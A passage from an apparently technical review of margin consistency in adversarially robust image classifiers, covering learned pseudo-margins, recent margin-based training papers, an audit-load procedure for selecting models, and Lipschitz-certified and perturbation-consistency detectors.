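The improvement also shows that the features contain some of the missing information about the input margin. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the flat boundary in feature space hardly helped these networks, but a non-linear function of the same features helped a great deal. No function of the features could have recovered information that the earlier layers had discarded.

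The pseudo-margin still does not fully replace a margin-consistent network. Both new τ values are below 0.68, the lowest value among the 17 margin-consistent CIFAR-10 models. Detecting 95% of the vulnerable inputs wrongly flags half of the safe ones for the MMA network and 33.0% for the DyART network. The DyART figure is about the same as the worst among the consistent models.

Ngnawé and colleagues tried the method only on these two networks, so it is unclear whether it would also raise a τ of 0.75. It might not if the gap between that and a perfect correlation comes mostly from error in the measured margins or from information the features lack. Robust networks also tend to overfit, so training images may be farther from the boundary than test images with similar features. This would distort the size of the pseudo-margin and might also affect the order. Using images the classifier was not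 trained on would avoid this.

The method also loses some of the logit margin's advantages. At Croce and Hein's speed, measuring 5,000 input margins takes about 1.7 hours, and the developer must repeat this after retraining the classifier. If FAB systematically overestimates the margins of certain images, the small network can learn the same errors, and testing it against other FAB margins won't reveal them. An attacker might also look for perturbations that give a vulnerable image a large pseudo-margin. Ngnawé and colleagues leave inputs designed to mislead the score, and inputs from other distributions, to future research. Both are open problems for the logit margin too.

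### Recent methods that train on margins

Three papers from 2026 train on logit margins or on stable outputs, but none of them measures τ against the input margin, so their results don't show whether such training raises τ and accuracy together.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first is the square of the amount by which the correct class's logit margin falls short of 1. The second penalises differences between the model's outputs on an image and on a noisy or blurred copy. The "consistency" in the title refers to this second term and is unrelated to the order of two margins. For a ResNet-50, the combined loss raised accuracy from 87.63% to 91.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.41% to 69.23% on CIFAR-100. Calibration and accuracy on corrupted images also improved.

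The paper's theory relies on the familiar bound that an input margin is at least the logit margin divided by the network's maximum sensitivity near the image. On CIFAR-100, the average logit margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64 and a measure of sensitivity to random noise fell from 4.87 to 3.52, so their ratio more than doubled. (The paper gives the same two average margins for a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one pair needs checking.) But τ depends on how sensitivity varies from image to image, which these averages don't show. The rise in logit margins could even lower τ. If three images' logit margins rise from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to about 1, their order becomes hard to recover, and images with small logit margins are the ones an operator most needs to rank. The paper includes no adversarial attacks, so it reports neither input margins nor robust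 accuracy.

Sabouri Rad and colleagues cite margin consistency as the basis of their method for classifying lung tumours. Their training gives more weight to slides with small logit margins, up to 2.5 times the normal weight in the range they searched. Xu and colleagues had warned against using the logit margin in this way because a larger logit margin doesn't necessarily mean a larger input margin, and their own DyART network is an example of this. Weighting slides by their logit margins makes sense only if the network is already margin-consistent, and Sabouri Rad and colleagues report no attack that would establish this.

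Their loss also contains a contrastive term, which pulls the features of slides from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. They present it as a way to counter neural collapse, which is doubtful because the term itself rewards features that gather around one point per class. They found that it did make the clusters too compact, so they added a third term, Perturbation Fidelity, to preserve differences within each class. With all three terms, the accuracy of a ResNet-101 rose from 91.73% to 95.89%. There are only 143 slides, so the method's lead of 1.3 points over the best competing method amounts to about two slides. The third term's contribution is also unclear, because it is 1.4 to 2.7 points in one table but 0.1 to 0.6 in the text.

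The validation correlation of 0.64 between feature-space and logit margins is surprisingly low. With a linear final layer, the two should correlate almost perfectly unless the distances between pairs of weight vectors vary widely.

*FragileFlow* comes closest to reporting vulnerability and accuracy together. It covers language models that answer multiple-choice questions and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its training term focuses on perturbed inputs that the model gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin. For each correct answer, the term measures how much probability the model gives each wrong answer, and it penalises patterns in which the model repeatedly gives probability to the same wrong answers.

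In all 18 comparisons with language models, the term reduced the probability that the models gave to wrong answers on such inputs. Clean accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +3.1 points. For CLIP on photographs of pets, applying the term throughout training lowered the corresponding risk score from 63.5 to 61.5. Clean accuracy went from 89.5% to 89.8% and accuracy under attack from 20.3% to 20.8%, both within the variation between runs. These results suggest that training can reduce this kind of fragility with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

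The risk scores don't show what happens to τ, because they measure how much probability goes to wrong answers, not whether the logit margin ranks inputs correctly. They also count misclassified inputs, so they depend on accuracy by construction. For the language models, even defining τ would be difficult, because the perturbations are typing errors, distracting sentences and changes of format, which have no obvious common measure of distance. For CLIP, the perturbations are ordinary changes to pixel values, so researchers could run FAB on the networks trained with and without the extra term and compare their τ as well as both accuracies.

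## Choosing a model that is accurate and easy to audit

Someone choosing among finished classifiers doesn't need to know why τ varies between them, because they can measure each candidate on the kind of images it will classify. They should look at accuracy as well as the logit margin, since a model that is easy to audit may still be wrong or fragile too often to be useful.

### A selection procedure

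1. Choose the norm and the perturbation budget ε, and set a minimum clean accuracy and a minimum robust accuracy at that ε. Drop every model that falls below either.
2. Take about 1,000 images from the deployment data and estimate their input margins in each remaining model.
3. Compute τ, the share V of vulnerable inputs, and FPR@95, the share of safe inputs that a threshold wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.
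4. Compute each model's audit load, the share of all inputs that this threshold sends for closer checking, and compare the models on it.
5. For the chosen model, fix the logit-margin threshold λ on new images.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after any retraining or change in the data, and check both accuracies again.

The accuracy minimums come first because an audit can't make up for a model that fails them. Checking them is also the only step that needs labels, since neither margin depends on the correct class. An operator with plenty of unlabelled images can do everything else.

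At a fixed ε, the audit load matters more than τ. But τ covers all distances from the boundary, so it is useful when two models have similar audit loads and the operator may later need a different ε. A very low τ is also a reason to run a second attack, in case the first one measured the input margins inaccurately.

### Audit load in three CIFAR-10 models

If the threshold catches 95% of the vulnerable inputs, then

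audit load = 0.95 · V + FPR@95 · (1 − V)

The first term is the share of inputs that are vulnerable and flagged, and the second is the share that are false alarms. An operator who has estimated the input margins knows V. For published models, clean and robust accuracy give bounds on V. It is at least clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that are vulnerable but correctly classified. It is at most one minus robust accuracy, which also includes every misclassified input.

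The table applies this to three of the models that Ngnawé and colleagues measured at 8/255, using the paper's labels. XU80 is the DyART network, one of the two exceptions with a low τ. WA80 is a WideResNet-28-10 trained partly on images from a diffusion model, and AD20 is a ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues published in 2022. The last two columns follow from the paper's figures but do not appear in it.

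| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | τ | FPR@95 | V | Audit load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XU80 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 0.43 | 83.42% | 30% to 36% | 87% to 88% |
| WA80 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 0.74 | 17.60% | 25% to 33% | 37% to 43% |
| AD20 | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.81 | 13.42% | 33% to 48% | 41% to 52% |

Suppose a model needs at least 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, which all three models achieve. XU80 has the highest clean accuracy, but its operator would have to check almost nine inputs in ten. Choosing WA80 instead lowers clean accuracy by 1.25 points, raises robust accuracy by 3.4 points and at least halves the audit load. Repairing XU80 with its learned pseudo-margin would reduce its load to 51–55%, still well above WA80's.

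AD20 has the highest τ and the fewest false alarms per safe input, but its load is larger than WA80's because more of its inputs are vulnerable. With the upper limit for V, correctly flagged vulnerable inputs make up 45% of all AD20's inputs and false alarms make up 7%, compared with 31% and 12% for WA80. Even a detector with no false alarms would have to flag 45% of AD20's inputs to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones, which is more than WA80's total load.

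The two ranges overlap slightly, so either model could have the heavier load. WA80's would be heavier only if at least 60% of its misclassified inputs were vulnerable and at most 20% of AD20's were. AD20's load is heavier whenever the vulnerable share of misclassified inputs is similar in both models.

The same pattern holds across the 17 margin-consistent CIFAR-10 models. Their audit load has a correlation of −0.95 with robust accuracy if V is at its upper limit and −0.79 if V is at its lower limit. The corresponding correlations with τ are −0.39 and −0.58. Much of the correlation with robust accuracy follows from the formula for audit load, since a more robust model has fewer vulnerable inputs. Audit load therefore depends on robust accuracy even if τ does not, so an operator who wants less checking should look for a more robust model as well as a consistent one.

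Robust accuracy also affects what share of the inputs that pass the audit are vulnerable. Every threshold here misses 5% of the vulnerable inputs, but with the upper limit for V, about one in 35 of the inputs that pass is vulnerable for WA80, one in 20 for AD20 and one in seven for XU80. An operator who takes "95% detection" to mean that 95% of accepted inputs are safe would seriously underestimate the risk with XU80.

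A load of 43% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a model with a load of 42% isn't clearly better than one with 43%. When two models' loads are this close, the choice can be based on clean accuracy, running costs or τ.

### Fixing the threshold and keeping it valid

The threshold λ is specific to each trained network. Ngnawé and colleagues list a λ of 2.14 for WA80 and 1.33 for AD20 at 8/255. Even among CIFAR-10 models that share WA80's architecture, λ ranges from 1.69 to 2.82. Anyone who retrains a model and keeps the old λ may therefore miss many vulnerable inputs or flag far too many safe ones.

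The operator should set λ on images that were not used to choose the model, because reusing the same images makes the result look slightly too good. The 500 attacked images that Ngnawé and colleagues used to estimate robust accuracy are a reasonable minimum. For WA80, about 150 of them would be vulnerable. A threshold that catches 95% of those 150 will catch roughly 91% to 99% of all vulnerable inputs. An operator who needs to catch at least 95% can choose a λ that misses no more than two of the 150. The binomial distribution then gives 98% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 95%. This stricter rule raises λ and adds false alarms, so the operator should recompute the audit load with the new λ.

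After deployment, the share of flagged inputs takes no extra work to monitor. If it rises from 43% to 55%, the data have probably changed. Even a change in the mix of classes can alter the share, because robust models protect some classes better than others. A steady share is weaker evidence that the flags are still reliable, because the logit margins could keep the same distribution while becoming a worse guide to the input margins. Detecting that would require attacking a new sample of inputs from time to time.

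### Limits of a logit-margin audit

A flagged prediction can still be correct. WA80 misclassifies 7.56% of the test images but flags at least 37%, so a reviewer who only checks the predicted class will find nothing to correct in at least about four in five flagged images. Flags are more useful for choosing which inputs to test further, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest sending flagged inputs to a stronger attack or to formal verification. A misclassified image can also be far from the decision boundary, in which case it passes the audit without review.

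The audit also gives no guarantee for any single input. It misses some vulnerable inputs by design, and its threshold is only as reliable as the attack used to measure the input margins. The input margin also measures only the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, so two images can have the same margin even if almost every direction leads to a different decision for one and only a few directions do for the other.

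Like the pseudo-margin, the audit is untested on shifted data and on inputs crafted to defeat it. It may still be able to detect altered inputs. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to a point x′ where the model's decision is different. Then x′ is vulnerable too, because x lies within ε of it and gets a different decision. If the model were perfectly margin-consistent on altered images too, a suitable threshold would flag every successful attack of size at most ε.

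No model is that consistent, and an attacker can exploit the exceptions. In Ngnawé and colleagues' results, most images altered by FAB have logit margins far below the detection threshold, but FAB stops just across the decision boundary. An attacker trying to avoid the audit would use the whole perturbation budget to search for a point with a large logit margin in favour of the wrong class.

### Networks with a certified minimum margin

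Limiting how fast a network's output can change also limits what such a search can find. A network has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

As shown earlier, such a limit also caps the logit margin near the boundary. With ℓ2 distances the cap is √2 · L per unit of distance, so

d_in(x) ≥ d_out(x) / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is a certified lower bound on the input margin, so it holds against every possible attack. An operator who sets λ = √2 · L · ε therefore catches every vulnerable input without attacking any images first.

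The bound does not imply margin consistency, because an input far from the boundary can still have a small logit margin. Take a network with L = 1:

| Input | Input margin | Largest logit margin allowed | Actual logit margin | Certified minimum input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.27 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Both inputs satisfy the bound and both certificates are correct, but the logit margins rank A and B in the wrong order. At ε = 0.5 only A is vulnerable, yet any logit-margin threshold that flags A also flags B. To guarantee the order, the logit margin would also have to grow at some minimum rate with distance from the boundary. For example, if it were always between 0.5 and 1.4 times the input margin, two inputs could be in the wrong order only if the farther one was less than 2.8 times as far from the boundary as the nearer one.

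In October 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, applied the bound to images that an attacker has already altered. If the attacker moves x by at most ε to x′ and changes the decision, then

d_out(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε − d_out(x)

The attacker must use part of the budget to reduce the original logit margin to zero, and only the rest can build a margin for the wrong class. The defender never sees x, so they assume the worst case, d_out(x) = 0. The test therefore flags every input whose logit margin is below √2 · L · ε, which is 0.42 when L = 1 and ε = 0.3.

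On SortNet, a network built to have L = 1, the test detected every successful attack on CIFAR-10 images, as the proof requires. It also flagged 10.5% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. A detector based on SortNet's own certified distances flagged 22%, 59% and 86% at the same values of ε. Zhang and colleagues present their lower rates as an advantage, but by their formulas the two rules are identical if they use the same L and norm, so the improvement probably comes from a tighter calculation of the distances.

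Networks like SortNet give up clean accuracy for a small Lipschitz constant L, and for ordinary networks the known bounds on L are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimate a local value of L for each input by comparing it with a slightly perturbed copy. One version of their detector also uses a nearby point with a larger logit margin, which it finds by following the gradient. On an ordinary VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, this version rejected every successful attack they tried, but it also rejected 29.9% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1 and 93.6% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With adversarial training, it rejected 32.2% of unaltered images at the 0.5 budget and still caught 99.6% of attacks.

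These false-positive rates count all unaltered images, whether or not they are vulnerable, so they correspond to audit load, not FPR@95. The ten ℓ2 models of Ngnawé and colleagues have audit loads of 22% to 47% at the same budget, using the upper limit for V. The adversarially trained VGG16 is within that range, so neither method clearly needs less checking. The logit margin is much faster because it comes with the prediction, whereas this detector takes about 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The detector's advantage is that Zhang and colleagues tested it on altered images.

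With a local estimate of L, the guarantee covers an attack only if the estimate exceeds a value that depends on the original image, which an operator doesn't have. At ε = 0.1, Zhang and colleagues count 75% of the attacks on the ordinary VGG16 as both rejected and certified, but this figure describes a test set, and an operator couldn't tell whether the certificate covers a particular input in deployment. When the attack instead aimed for the largest possible margin in favour of the wrong class, the detector still rejected every successful attempt, but the certified share fell to 8.5%. A more conservative estimate of L raised that share to 77.5%, though Zhang and colleagues report that such estimates also increase false alarms and running time.

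The method is much weaker in ℓ∞. On an ordinary VGG16, it rejected 90.5% of unaltered images at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. For ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, a margin-consistent robust model is more practical, though it provides no certificate. If missing an attack would be unacceptable, a network with a known Lipschitz constant may be worth using despite its lower accuracy and heavier load.

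### Whether to add a stability check

Another way to strengthen an audit is to alter each input slightly and see whether the prediction changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, also from October 2026, tested this with six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the confidence changes.

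The consistency check did not justify its extra computation for finding wrong predictions on unaltered images. Across 16 convolutional networks on four datasets, the consistency score had an average AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for softmax confidence and 87.4% for the logit margin. It also took 8 to 15 times as long because each image needs seven forward passes instead of one. The extra passes add little because the logit margin, which the first pass already gives, mostly determines whether a prediction flips.

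The check did help when confidence was misleading. On images with added noise, it identified errors better than the logit margin by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. Combining it with confidence helped on noisy images only if the combination was trained on labelled examples of similar noise, which an operator will often lack. The check also helped detect PGD attacks on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked from unaltered images with an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 37.0% for softmax confidence, which is worse than guessing. At 8/255, the consistency score's AUROC was 72.6%, while softmax confidence's was only 2.3% because the attack had made the networks extremely confident in wrong classes.

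This result is also a reason for caution about margin audits. In all 42 runs at every budget, the consistency score also separated attacked from unaltered images better than the logit margin did. These networks had no robust training, so the same failure may be much milder in a margin-consistent robust model, but that would need to be tested.

An attacker who knows about the stability check can partly avoid it. When the attack put a heavy weight on keeping predictions stable, the check's AUROC fell to 9% at 4/255, but only 6% of attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% without this weight. The paper concludes that an attacker can rarely both change the prediction and avoid the check. With a lighter weight, though, 70% of attacks changed the prediction and the AUROC was only 67%. For a margin-consistent model, a stability check therefore makes most sense as an extra test where noise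 or tampering is likely, rather than as a routine step.

The paper also offers a guarantee that needs only the logit margin at deployment. The operator applies the six changes to unlabelled calibration images and records √2 times the largest distance each image's logits move. With 1,000 images and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. If new images come from the same source, on average at most 5% of them will have a logit margin above the threshold and still change class under one of the six changes.

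This bound held in all 84 runs, and the worst run had a rate of 0.3%. But the share of images above the threshold ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. The guarantee also covers only those six mild changes, which are far easier to withstand than an attack.

The same method could set the threshold λ for a margin audit. The operator would attack 500 calibration images and record each image's logit margin if the attack succeeds within ε, or zero if it fails. For an error rate of 2%, λ would be the 491st smallest recorded value. On average, at most 2% of new images from the same source would be vulnerable to that attack and still pass the audit. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, this guarantee would not cover stronger attacks or images that an attacker has already altered.
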